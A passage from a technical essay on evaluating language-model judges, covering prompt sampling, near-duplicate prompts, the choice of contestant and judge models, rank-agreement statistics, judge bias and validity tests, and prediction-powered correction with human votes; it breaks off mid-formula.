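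The creative set has 250 prompts, which is enough to give a useful overall result for writing but too few to support separate claims about poems, jokes and stories. A creative-writing label also isn't a good substitute for a roleplay or counterfactual one. *Chatbot Arena Categories* lists a request to act human in a Turing test and the question "what is the true motive of life?" among its creative examples.

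### When the weights decide the winner

If model A beats model B on 60% of writing prompts and 45% of mathematics prompts, the overall winner depends on the weight given to each type of prompt.

| Weight on writing | A's overall win rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 48% |
| 33.3% | 50% |
| 50% | 52.5% |

If every prompt in Arena-Hard v2 counted equally, writing would have a weight of one third and the two models would tie. Weighting the two sets of prompts equally would put model A ahead. The right choice depends on which users or tasks the ranking is for.

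Such reversals happen with real models. In the scores listed by Liu, Yu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 beats o4-mini (at its high setting) on creative writing, with 89.2% against 79.8%, but loses to it on hard prompts, with 48.5% against 81.2%. *Chatbot Arena Categories* reports a similar pattern in human votes, where o1-mini did better on mathematics than rivals of similar overall strength but did poorly on creative writing. It also reports that the rankings for different categories correlate fairly highly, so most large gaps between models will remain if the weights change.

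Weights taken from user traffic go out of date. The share of coding, mathematics and other hard prompts on Chatbot Arena has grown since 2023, and hard prompts are more common during the school year. A one-month sample and a full-year sample could therefore favour different models.

### Near-duplicates

Ten versions of "write a story about a dragon who fears fire" are worth little more than one. If a sample of *n* prompts consists of groups of *m* similar ones, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, it contains about as much information as

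$$\frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent prompts. Miller gives a measured example from MGSM, a benchmark with 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each. Treating all 2,500 items as independent gives a standard error of 0.86 points for a model's accuracy, but allowing for the repeated questions raises it to 1.62. The 2,500 items are therefore worth only about 700 independent ones.

Arena-Hard has a milder version of this problem because it uses two prompts per topic. In the dataset on Hugging Face, for example, the topic "Concurrency, Sockets, and Webhooks" has one prompt about interrupted reads and another about reading network packets in C++. If results on the two prompts in each topic had a correlation of 0.5, the 500 prompts would give only as much information as 333 independent ones.

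Deleting near-duplicate prompts is right for a claim about the range of possible tasks, but it distorts a claim about users. If a thousand people ask for the same dragon story, a model that tells it badly disappoints all of them. For a claim about users, the developer should judge a few versions of the request and weight the result by how often people make it.

### Prompts written by a contestant

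Developers often have a model write the prompts because doing so is cheap, as they did for the Vicuna set and WritingPreferenceBench. If that model is also being judged, it may have an advantage, because its prompts may favor subjects and formats it handles well and are unlikely to include requests it would misinterpret. Prompts written by one model may also resemble one another, which reduces the effective number of questions.

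A developer can measure the advantage a model gains from writing the prompts by having model A, model B and some people each write a set, then comparing A's win rate across the three sets. Detecting a 6-point difference between two sets at two standard errors takes about 560 prompts per set. It's easier to use prompts from people, or from a model that neither competes nor judges, than to measure the advantage. Splitting the writing equally between A and B removes the bias only if both gain equally from their own prompts.

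### A sampling plan

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two models responds better to chatbot users' writing, roleplay and counterfactual prompts. A reasonable plan is to test both on 250 prompts from each category.

| Category | Source | Groups to cover | What counts as one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | User logs | Stories, poems, scripts, humour, letters, advertising | One request |
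| Roleplay | User logs | Known and invented characters; short and long conversations | One conversation, however many turns it has |
| Counterfactual | User logs, topped up by people if necessary | History, science, everyday life, rewritten stories | One premise, such as a world without the Suez Canal |

The developer should draw from a full year of logs and take no more than one prompt per user. A classifier can find candidates, but people need to check them. With a classifier like Arena's and a similar mix of traffic, about 3,500 random prompts would yield 375 that the classifier labels as creative writing, and about 250 of those labels would be correct. People should also read some of the rejected prompts, because a classifier that misses unusual requests makes the sample less varied.

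Software can group the prompts in each category by topic. Picking topics with probability proportional to their size, and then one prompt at random from each, keeps the sample close to real traffic while limiting near-duplicates. Taking a second prompt from about 25 of the topics would show how strongly results within a topic are correlated. The developer should not filter prompts by difficulty. If users send too few counterfactual questions, people can write more, but the developer should report those results separately because they are not direct evidence about the questions users ask.

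The developer can use another 50 prompts per category, on different topics, to adjust the judge's instructions. The 250 test prompts should stay unused until the instructions and category weights are final. The developer then gives the judge each pair of answers in both orders, and reruns about 50 prompts per category to measure how often the outcomes change.

Each category's win rate would have a standard error of about 3.2 points. The test would detect a true win rate of 59% about four times in five, but would often miss one of 55%. The 750 prompts would represent only three kinds of task, so to support a claim about open-ended tasks in general, the developer could list 100 kinds of request, from wedding toasts to alternative histories, pick 30 at random and collect ten prompts of each. If the models' relative strength varies by 10 points between kinds, the standard error from those 300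 prompts would be about 3.4 points.

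## Choosing the models and the judges

A judge's rank agreement depends on both the prompts and the models in the test. Almost any judge can tell a leading model's stories from a tiny model's, so a test with wide gaps in ability makes a judge look good. Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help, because they can agree with one another just by having the same preferences.

### Three tiers of models

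Suppose a developer validates a judge on 12 models: four strong, four middling and four weak. The judge always puts the tiers in the right order but guesses within them. Of the 66 pairs of models, 48 span two tiers and 18 fall within one. The judge gets all 48 right and, on average, 9 of the 18, so its expected tau is

$$\tau = \frac{48 + 9 - 9}{66} = \frac{48}{66} \approx 0.73$$

This judge can't tell closely matched models apart. It would identify the best model only one time in four, despite a fairly high tau of 0.73.

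The table gives the expected tau for other groupings of 12 models, again for a judge that orders the groups correctly and guesses the order within each group.

| Groups | Pairs that span two groups | Expected tau |
|---|---|---|
| One very weak model and 11 close rivals | 11 | 0.17 |
| Two groups of six | 36 | 0.55 |
| Three groups of four | 48 | 0.73 |
| Four groups of three | 54 | 0.82 |
| Six groups of two | 60 | 0.91 |

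Remeli and Hardt's tau of 0.88 with 12 models on MMLU-Pro falls between the values in the last two rows. A judge could reach that tau without being able to tell apart models ranked next to each other.

### The lesson from machine translation

Researchers who test automatic metrics for translation quality met this problem years ago. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined results from the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation. The organisers had checked each metric against human ratings using Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. On English-to-German translation, a metric called YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 across 22 systems. Without two outliers, including one very poor system, the correlation was −0.01.

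One bad system can inflate the correlation between a judge's scores and people's scores. Suppose the two sets of scores are unrelated across ten models, and we add an eleventh model that both the judge and the people place ten standard deviations below the average of the rest. Pearson's correlation rises from 0 to 0.90, while the expected tau is only 0.18. Tau is much less sensitive to a single outlier, but it still rises when a judge separates tiers of models.

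Outliers can also make a metric look worse than it is. YiSi-2 gave a high score to one poor English-to-Russian system, and removing that system raised the metric's correlation from −0.77 to 0.13.

Testing only the best few systems isn't a good solution either. On German-to-English translation, Mathur and colleagues found that BLEU, a metric that counts word sequences shared with a human translation, correlated perfectly with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth. For the top four, a set that differs by only one system, the correlation was −1. Low agreement on a few closely matched systems can therefore be noise, so it doesn't prove that a judge is bad.

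Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, measured the effect of spread directly. Across all pairs of 16 summarisation systems, the metric BERTScore had a tau of 0.77 with human judgments. On the 20% of pairs with the closest BERTScores, tau was 0.42. They also tested ROUGE, which counts word sequences shared with a human summary, on pairs whose scores differed by at most half a point, about the size of a typical published improvement. Tau was 0.08 on one dataset and 0 on another.

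These figures are rough, because a fifth of the pairs is only 24 and the human rankings were unstable. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) adds that collecting the human labels again could change the result.

Deutsch and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for pairs of systems with small and large gaps, and asking people to compare close systems directly. They also recommend scoring systems on the whole test set, even if people have judged only part of it. This narrowed their confidence intervals by 16% on one dataset and 51% on the other. For a language-model judge, these recommendations mean running the judge on every prompt and collecting human votes on close pairs.

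Those votes are expensive, since it can take hundreds or thousands of them to separate two close models.

Another remedy is to account for uncertainty. Ordinary pairwise accuracy penalises a metric as much for reversing two systems that people can barely tell apart as for reversing two that differ greatly. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) proposes soft pairwise accuracy, which replaces right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure based on statistical significance. It was more stable than ordinary pairwise accuracy when the number of systems or human annotations changed. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), the 2024 translation conference used it as its official measure for ranking systems.

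### When close pairs matter

Brocai and Becker argue that mistakes on close pairs do little damage to a ranking. Their six small judges ranked the 200 school texts and also ranked 200 student essays by quality. Brocai and Becker then checked which measures of consistency predicted how well a judge's ranking matched the human one.

| Measure | Correlation with ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same verdict after swapping the order, pairs far apart | 0.90 |
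| Same verdict after swapping the order, all pairs | 0.56 |
| Same verdict after swapping the order, close pairs | 0.25 |
| Share of triples with non-transitive verdicts | −0.61 |

Only the first correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano kept their verdicts about equally often (80% and 78%), but mini's ranking correlated at 0.83 with the teachers' and nano's at only 0.69.

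This is good evidence that consistency on distant pairs matters, but weaker evidence that overall consistency doesn't matter, because six judges on two datasets give only 12 data points. Even if those points were independent, a correlation of 0.56 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.86. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that their test could have missed moderate effects.

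Their argument also depends on what the ranking is for. A teacher sorting 200 texts by difficulty loses little if two similar ones change places. But a developer choosing between the two best models, or checking whether an update improved a model's roleplay, has only one pair to get right, and it's probably a close one. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and for leaderboards of closely matched models.

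A judge that can only sort models into tiers is therefore good enough for discarding weak models, but not for choosing among the rest. That choice is harder on open-ended tasks because strong models may differ more in style than in competence.

### What a varied set of models contains

Models can differ in ways that affect a judge even when they are equally good.

| What to vary | What to include | What it can reveal about the judge |
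|---|---|---|
| Developer | Several, including some unrelated to the judge | Whether it favours its own family |
| Size | Large and small models from the same family | Whether it notices lost ability behind a familiar style |
| Training method | Models trained on human preferences, on checkable answers and on fiction | Whether it rewards habits that one kind of training produces |
| Strength | Close rivals as well as models far apart | Whether it can do more than recognise tiers |
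| Writing style | Strong models that write plainly and weak ones that write ornately | Whether it mistakes polish for quality |

These features should vary independently as far as possible. If every strong model uses elaborate imagery and no weak one does, a judge that simply rewards imagery will rank them perfectly. The developer can separate style from strength by asking the same model to write in several styles.

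A metric's agreement with people can depend heavily on the kind of system it scores. BLEU has hardly changed since 2002, but its agreement with people has varied from year to year. Mathur and colleagues suggest that agreement was low for most of 2006–2012 because strong rule-based translation systems tended to get low BLEU scores. Once neural systems dominated the competition, most metrics agreed well with people. Similarly, a judge of fiction that works on today's chatbots could underrate a good model that writes differently.

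Models fine-tuned from the same base do not provide independent evidence about a judge. They share much of their training and may use the same phrases, so a judge biased against those phrases will probably mark all of them down. Suppose a test has 12 models in four families of three, and the judge's errors have a correlation of 0.6 within each family. The formula used earlier for near-duplicate prompts gives 12/(1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 5.5, so the test provides about as much information on the judge's typical error as 5.5 unrelated models would.

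Related models are still useful for testing whether a judge detects what fine-tuning changed. But the developer should also calculate rank agreement leaving out one family at a time, to see whether the result depends on a single family.

### One opponent or all of them

The choice of models for a pairwise test also determines what each model is compared with. Comparing every model with a single baseline works best if verdicts are transitive, meaning that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

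Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a judge's preferences among three models' answers to the same instruction broke transitivity. They used 20 models and the instructions from AlpacaEval, where a judge compares each model with GPT-4-Turbo. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the rate was about 4% when the three models were far apart in strength and 8% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 21–23% in every case. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would break transitivity 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance by this measure.

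Position bias caused only some of the violations. With GPT-4-Turbo, others remained even on instructions where swapping the answers never changed a verdict. Showing pairs in both orders helped the stronger judge. Letting it declare ties made the problem worse, as did asking it to reason step by step, even though reasoning reduced position bias.

When the results were averaged over all the instructions, no complete cycles remained between models, but there were smaller inconsistencies. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry model would predict that GPT-4-Turbo also beats Opus 68% of the time. It actually won 72% of the time. Such differences are enough to change the order of closely ranked models. When the researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only four models kept the same rank throughout.

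They then compared all the models with one another and fitted Bradley-Terry scores. The table shows agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, with and without a correction for answer length. The number of misordered pairs follows from tau, since 20 models make 190 pairs.

| Method | Tau, no length correction | Pairs in the wrong order | Tau, length correction | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
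| One baseline | 0.632 | 35 | 0.821 | 17 |
| All against all | 0.684 | 30 | 0.863 | 13 |

With the length correction, the full tournament raised agreement from 82.1% to 86.3%, which means it put four more pairs in the right order. Correcting for length fixed 17 or 18 pairs, but part of that gain is probably because the Arena ranking used as the criterion was also corrected for style. The improvement from the tournament is plausible but small, and it comes from a single set of 20 models.

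In a full tournament, each new model has to face every existing one, so the number of matches it needs grows with the leaderboard. Xu, Ruis and colleagues propose a design that needs fewer matches and works like a binary search. After each match, it updates the new model's score and picks an opponent of similar strength. On a leaderboard of 64 models, a new model would face about six opponents instead of 64. In their tests, the results were nearly identical to those of the full tournament.

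Even in a full tournament, a model's win rate and rank depend on which other models are included. Suppose a judge prefers model A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. With one copy of each, all three models have a 50% win rate. If we add three fine-tuned versions of C that write just as C does, four of A's five opponents beat it 60% of the time, and its average falls to 44%. B beats those same four 60% of the time, so its average rises to 56% and it ranks first without having improved.

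### Judges from a contestant's family

GPT-4-Turbo was both the judge and one of the 20 contestants in that study. This arrangement is common, and it means self-preference can affect the ranking. Remeli and Hardt found that correcting for it rarely changed the order of models on closed-form questions, but their models also differed in accuracy. When two models write equally good stories, there is no such difference to outweigh a judge's bias.

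A panel of judges reduces self-preference but doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose a panel has one judge from each of families A, B and C, and each judge adds 6 percentage points to its own family's win rate against any other family. When A plays B, the two biases cancel. When A plays D, a family with no judge on the panel, one of the three judges is biased towards A, so A gains 2 points. D has the same disadvantage against B and C.

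The developer can avoid the problem by using only judges from model families that aren't being compared. If that isn't possible, the developer can exclude each judge from comparisons that involve its own family. Different pairs will then have different judges, so the ranking method has to account for differences between judges.

There is some evidence that using a variety of judges helps. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a varied panel of small judges outperformed one large judge and showed less bias towards its own models. Xu, Tan and colleagues also recommend panels drawn from several model families.

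Statistical correction offers only limited protection against a strong bias. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, added a biased source to four sets of verdicts. This source always favoured the same group of models and supplied about as many comparisons as all the original judges combined. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each method's rankings before and after the addition.

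| Dataset | Verdicts pooled equally | Yu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| MT-Bench | −0.11 | 0.23 |
| UltraFeedback | −0.26 | 0.62 |
| In-house data | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Their method did better on three datasets, but a correlation of 0.17 means that little of the original ranking was preserved, though the test was deliberately severe. When the researchers looked for family preferences in ordinary data, they treated the patterns as hypotheses to investigate, which is sensible because a judge may favour a family that really is better.

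### Estimating reliability without labels

Several methods are designed to identify, without human labels, which judges deserve more weight. For example, the reliability-weighted Bradley-Terry model described earlier gives little weight to a judge whose verdicts look random relative to the shared ranking.

Xu, Tan and colleagues tested their version on 20 Chatbot Arena models with a panel of ten judges. Weighting the judges raised the Spearman correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. With 20 models, three separate swaps of neighbouring models would give a correlation of 0.996, so the agreement is very close. But the models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which makes high agreement easier to reach. The weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which the researchers present as a correction. Its lead over Claude-v1 was 0.003, while each model's margin of error was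 about 0.2, so the data can't show which model is better.

In a second test, they mixed six weaker judges with two stronger ones. Weighting raised the correlation with the reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. However, they had produced that reference by applying the same weighting method to the full data, so the test shows that the method can reproduce its full-data ranking from less data, not that the ranking is correct.

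Qian and colleagues developed a similar method that uses the probabilities open-weight judges assign to each choice. They applied it to eight small judges of news summaries. Averaging the judges' probabilities gave a Spearman correlation of 0.45 with human scores, an equally weighted Bradley-Terry model gave 0.49, and the weighted version gave 0.505. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504. The panel's advantage was that nobody needed human labels to pick the best judge.

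The estimated weights correlated at 0.72 with the judges' actual performance and at 0.90 with how rarely their preferences formed cycles. On a set of dialogues, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.93. These methods therefore mainly detect internal consistency. Consistent judges were usually better in these tests, but a judge that always chose the longer story would also be perfectly consistent.

Giving each judge one weight also fails when judges disagree for good reasons. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with three answers to a coding problem: A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A coding expert prefers A to B 62% of the time, but two general-purpose judges each prefer A only 15% of the time. With equal weights, the panel prefers A to B 31% of the time and ranks B first, and more comparisons only make it more certain of this wrong ranking.

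Their own method separates the panel's consensus from each judge's lasting disagreements with it. This shows that the expert's ranking differs from the others', but the consensus still puts B first. To follow the expert instead, someone has to know that one judge is an expert and that correctness is what matters. On short stories, two judges with popular tastes and one with an editor's could produce the same pattern, and no one could tell from the verdicts alone which of them to follow.

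### Whether agreement can replace validation

It's tempting to treat agreement among judges as a sign that they are right, especially where no answer key exists. Suppose two judges agree on a share *g* of pairs, and that one answer in each pair is better by the criterion. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. When they agree, they may both be right or both wrong. Their average accuracy must therefore lie in this range:

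$$\frac{1 - g}{2} \;\le\; \text{average accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1 + g}{2}$$

If the judges agree on 60% of pairs, their average accuracy can't exceed 80%. If they agree on 90%, it can be anything from 5% to 95%, so high agreement doesn't show that the judges are accurate.

Two hypothetical panels each have five judges, and every judge is right on 70% of pairs. On the first panel, the judges make their mistakes independently. On the second, a shared taste makes all five choose the wrong answer on 20% of pairs, and on the rest each judge is independently right 87.5% of the time.

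| | Independent mistakes | Shared taste |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 70% | 70% |
| How often two judges agree | 58% | 83% |
| Accuracy of the majority of five | 84% | 79% |
| Accuracy with unlimited judges | 100% | 80% |

The judges with a shared taste agree much more often, so their panel looks more reliable, but its majority verdicts are less accurate. Adding more judges with the same taste can't raise the panel's accuracy above 80%.

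Weighting doesn't solve this. Xu, Tan and colleagues assume that judges' errors are independent given the models' strengths and each judge's reliability, and they leave shared biases to future work. Qian and colleagues explain that without a ground truth, their method can't distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

Shared errors occur in practice. Mathur and colleagues compared five translation metrics on 1,362 pairs of systems and found that all five shared more than half of each metric's errors, even though some metrics count matching words and others use neural networks. A more directly relevant example is the 14 language-model judges that all scored below 50% on WritingPreferenceBench's Chinese promotional texts. These judges came from several developers, so a panel drawn from many model families can still share preferences that differ from the human annotators'.

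A panel is still useful for deciding which pairs people should vote on, as long as they don't check only the pairs on which the judges disagree. In the shared-taste example, the five judges are unanimous on 61% of pairs, and about a third of those unanimous verdicts are wrong. People who checked only the disputed pairs would miss every error caused by the shared taste. A random sample of 100 unanimous verdicts would contain about 33 errors, compared with one or two if the judges' mistakes were independent.

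## What evidence would show that a judge works across task types

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when asked again, and valid if its verdicts track what they are supposed to measure, such as correctness or readers' preferences. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kg for everyone is reliable but not valid. A developer who claims that a judge works across task types has to show that it is valid on each type, but the easiest checks mostly measure reliability.

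### Reliability without validity

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 verdicts on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. The study measured agreement with the labels, consistency across repeated comparisons, and position and length bias. It used a single prompt template and switched off built-in reasoning in models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so some judges may do better in normal use.

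Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with a test–retest score of 0.992 out of 1. But it also had a position bias of 0.192, meaning one position won about 69% of the time instead of 50%, and its agreement with the JudgeBench labels was the third lowest. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same problem to a lesser degree. Both judges' verdicts were repeatable partly because each judge consistently favored one position.

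Validity on one benchmark also said little about validity on another. The table gives Cohen's kappa for five of the judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench (human preferences) | JudgeBench (correct answers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.484 | 0.782 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 |

Opus's kappa on correct answers is nearly three times GPT-4o's, but its agreement with people is only slightly higher. A judge can therefore get much better at recognising correct answers while barely improving at matching human preferences. Disagreement among people limits the kappa a judge can reach on MT-Bench, but the limit is probably above 0.5, since the 81% ceiling that Zheng and colleagues calculated for agreement with ties included would correspond to a kappa of about 0.7.

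The order of the judges changed too. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth on MT-Bench to 19th on JudgeBench (listed as 20th in one passage). Some of this change is noise, because judges ranked next to each other on MT-Bench differ by only 0.006 on average.

Norman and colleagues also warn that plain percentages overstate agreement, and report that the percentages on MT-Bench were 34–41 points higher than kappa. They are right that percentages overstate agreement, but correcting for chance can't explain a gap that large. If three outcomes are equally common, 82% agreement gives a kappa of 0.73, not the figure of about 0.48 that they report. The percentages may leave out ties while the kappas include them. With ties included, Zheng and colleagues reported 66% agreement for GPT-4, which gives a kappa of 0.49 by the same calculation.

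From these results, Norman and colleagues derive a minimum protocol for anyone about to use a judge:

1. Report kappa or a similar chance-corrected measure alongside any percentage.
2. Show each pair in both orders, and report how far the win rate of the first position is from 50%.
3. Repeat the test at least three times at the lowest randomness setting, with stored responses switched off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
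5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

A judge could complete every step of the protocol and still be no use for choosing between stories. Only the fourth step concerns transfer, and a developer could satisfy it with MT-Bench and JudgeBench, although just 20 of MT-Bench's 80 prompts are for writing or roleplay. The protocol also doesn't require developers to measure how often human raters agree with each other, and it sets no minimum kappa.

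*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also suggests recording what the software does when it can't read a verdict. If it counts every unreadable reply as a win for the first answer, for example, the results will look stable because of that rule rather than because the judge is consistent.

### A study of transfer, step by step

The researchers use only closed-form questions to choose the judge's model version, its instruction, its rule for ties and its way of handling the order of the two answers. The instruction should ask which answer is better, so that it also suits stories. The researchers then leave the judge unchanged.

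To show that a judge works across task types, researchers would need to test it on writing, roleplay and counterfactual questions without using any of these types to choose or adjust it. Holding out individual prompts isn't enough, because a judge can do well on new prompts of a familiar kind and still fail on others. LitBench's reward model did well on new stories from the forum it was trained on but badly on most other writing.

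For each task type, the researchers might take 200 pairs of answers from models of similar quality and 200 from models of very different quality. They should use a pilot with separate readers to decide beforehand which models are close. If they instead called a pair close whenever the main readers split evenly, every judge would score about 50% on close pairs because of how those pairs were chosen.

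Several qualified people should compare each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which. Who is qualified depends on the criterion. Fiction editors can assess whether a story is publishable, and people who roleplay for fun can assess whether a roleplay is enjoyable.

The judge's agreement rate should be compared with a human rate measured the same way. With six readers per pair, the researchers can compare each reader in turn with the majority of the other five, then compare the judge with the same majorities. This avoids the problem in the MT-Bench figures, where a judge could beat the human rate just by siding with the majority.

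Suppose each of six readers independently picks the more popular answer 75% of the time. Each reader then matches the majority of the other five on 70% of pairs. A judge that picks the more popular answer 85% of the time matches the majority of five readers on 78% of pairs, and a judge that always picks it matches them on 90%. A judge can therefore do better than the average reader and still fall well short of the 90% maximum.

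**The evidence should include a comparison with simple baselines.** One baseline is to choose the longer answer. Another is to choose the answer from the model with higher accuracy on closed-form questions. A judge that does no better than this second baseline adds nothing to the ranking by closed-form accuracy.

A third baseline is a small program that uses only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained several such predictors, and the best of them reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench and 62.4% of the labels in RewardBench. RewardBench's designers had tried to stop judges from scoring well just by preferring longer answers, which left the shorter answer correct in 59.7% of pairs.

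MT-Bench's experts agreed with each other 81% of the time, excluding ties. That is only about 14 points more than a judge could score from surface features alone, so a judge has little room to show that it responds to anything else. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the votes favor longer answers because the votes are flawed or because people really prefer longer answers.

Evaluators should define failure for each task type before they test the judge. For example, a judge could fail if it doesn't clearly beat the best baseline on close pairs, or if it scores more than five points below the average reader on distant ones. If the results are too uncertain to decide, the judge should count as not validated. On 200 pairs, a score of 62% has a 95% interval of about 55–69%, so it would not clearly beat a length-based baseline that scores 57%.

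This plan needs 400 pairs of answers for each of three task types and six verdicts on each pair, or 7,200 verdicts. At ten minutes per verdict, that is 1,200 hours of reading.

Even so, it tests only one judge. To show that success on closed-form questions predicts success on stories, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with many judges. With 20 judges, the correlation between the two scores would have to exceed about 0.44 to be distinguishable from zero. The human verdicts are expensive to collect, but they can be reused for every judge.

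### Tests that need fewer human verdicts

A developer can damage a good story in a known way and check whether the judge's verdict changes. They can also change only the story's surface, for example by removing bold type, and check that the verdict stays the same. The developer needs both tests, because a judge that reacts to any change passes the first and one that always gives the same verdict passes the second.

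Chen and colleagues ran both tests on scientific claims. Some edits made a claim go further than its evidence, for instance by extending it from one river basin to all basins or by deleting "may". Surface edits changed only the format, word order or formality. Seven judges graded each version, and the researchers chose a cutoff for each judge that kept its verdict stable on at least 90% of surface edits.

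On average, the judges kept the same verdict for 94.5% of the surface edits but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning. They detected 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim's scope and 26.2% of those that made a claim more certain. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1% overall. All seven judges were small or inexpensive models that graded one sentence at a time, so a strong judge comparing two versions might detect more.

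The study also shows why people have to check the edits. Three annotators read all 478 edits without knowing which version was the original. Some padding that was meant to be harmless, such as "as is well known", turned out to add a claim. Even after the researchers filtered out such phrases, the annotators couldn't agree on whether extra explanation changed the meaning. The researchers therefore excluded both kinds of lengthening edit, under a rule they had set in advance.

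Surface tests are harder to design for fiction because style is part of a story's quality. Breaking a long paragraph into short ones, for example, may ruin its rhythm. Tests on stories should therefore use only changes that several readers have agreed make no difference to quality.

Damage is easier to define. For example, the last scene might give away a secret that no one has discovered. A judge that sees the original next to the damaged copy can find the fault just by looking for differences. A more realistic test compares each copy with the same rival story and measures how much the damage lowers the win rate. The win rate should keep falling as the number of faults rises from one to two to four.

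A third test uses open-ended prompts with some checkable requirements, such as a request for a detective story under 500 words in which the culprit appears in the first scene. When only one of two stories meets the requirements, a program or a quick reading can check whether the judge picked it. The most informative pairs are those where the better-written story breaks a requirement.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it can't show |
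|---|---|---|
| Known damage | The judge notices these faults | That it can choose between two sound stories, or notice faults nobody thought to insert |
| Surface changes | These features don't sway the judge | That the judge responds to quality at all |
| Mixed tasks | The judge applies stated requirements, even against an attractive rival | That it shares readers' taste when both answers comply |

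Failing one of these tests is strong evidence against a judge. Passing all three is a reason to go ahead with the expensive study.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few human votes

A developer can use the judge without fully trusting it or paying people to read everything. In prediction-powered inference, the judge compares every pair and people vote on a random sample of them. The developer then uses the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on that sample to correct the judge's overall result.

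Suppose a judge prefers model A on 58% of 1,800 prompts. On another 200 prompts from the same source, both the judge and people vote, and A wins 60% according to the judge but 52% according to people. The judge overstates A's win rate by 8 points there, so the corrected figure for the 1,800 is 50%. More generally,

$$\hat\theta = \lambda J_N + (H_n - \lambda J_n)$$

where *J<sub>N</sub>* is the judge's win rate for A on the prompts without human votes, and *J<sub>n</sub>* and *H<sub>n</sub>* are the judge's and people's win rates on the shared sample. The weight λ sets how far to rely on the judge. At 1 it gives the correction above, and at 0 it uses human votes alone.

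Without the correction, the judge's result would be 58% with a margin of error of about 2 points, which looks precise but is wrong. The corrected margin is wider because it includes the uncertainty about the judge.

How much the judge helps depends on how often it disagrees with people. In this table, the judge and the people each split about evenly between the two models, and the last column shows how many human votes would give the same precision without a judge. With the 200 human votes alone, the standard error is 3.5 points.

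| Judge and people disagree on | Standard error, λ = 1 | Standard error, best λ | Equivalent number of human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of pairs | 2.0 points | 1.8 points | 740 |
| 15% | 3.0 points | 2.6 points | 360 |
| 30% | 4.0 points | 3.3 points | 230 |

If the judge disagrees with human voters 5% of the time, which is plausible for easy closed-form questions, combining its verdicts with 200 human votes gives an estimate as precise as one from 740 human votes. At 30% disagreement, a typical figure for fiction, the judge adds the equivalent of only about 30 votes, and giving it full weight makes the estimate worse than ignoring it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a different correction, based on the judge's error rates, and also finds that the corrected estimate is better than one from human votes alone only under some conditions.

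*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea to whole rankings by giving each model a range of possible positions instead of a single rank. For example, if two of 12 models are clearly better than model M and five are clearly worse, M's range is third to seventh.

They tested the method on 12 Chatbot Arena models, using a judge's verdicts on 6,336 comparisons and human votes on 990 of them (15 for each pair of models). They checked the results against a ranking based on human votes on all 6,336. With GPT-4 as the only judge, the most likely rank was wrong for seven of the 12 models, including the top two. With the correction, it was wrong for three. The uncorrected ranking was less accurate but looked more certain because its ranges were narrower. Adding verdicts from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus to the 990 human votes gave better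 results than the votes alone, but adding verdicts from the weaker GPT-3.5 did not.

People must vote on a random sample of pairs, not just on those where the judge seemed unsure. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) identifies non-random selection as a known cause of failure in prediction-powered inference. A developer can still collect more votes where they are most useful, as long as the chance of selecting each pair is known and the analysis accounts for it. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of evaluation where the judge predicts those ratings poorly, which would mean more for stories than for arithmetic.

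Another approach adjusts the individual scores. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that the judge's underlying score *Z<sub>judge</sub>* is a distorted version of the human one:

$$Z_{\text{judge}} = \beta Z_{\text{human}} + \gamma X$$
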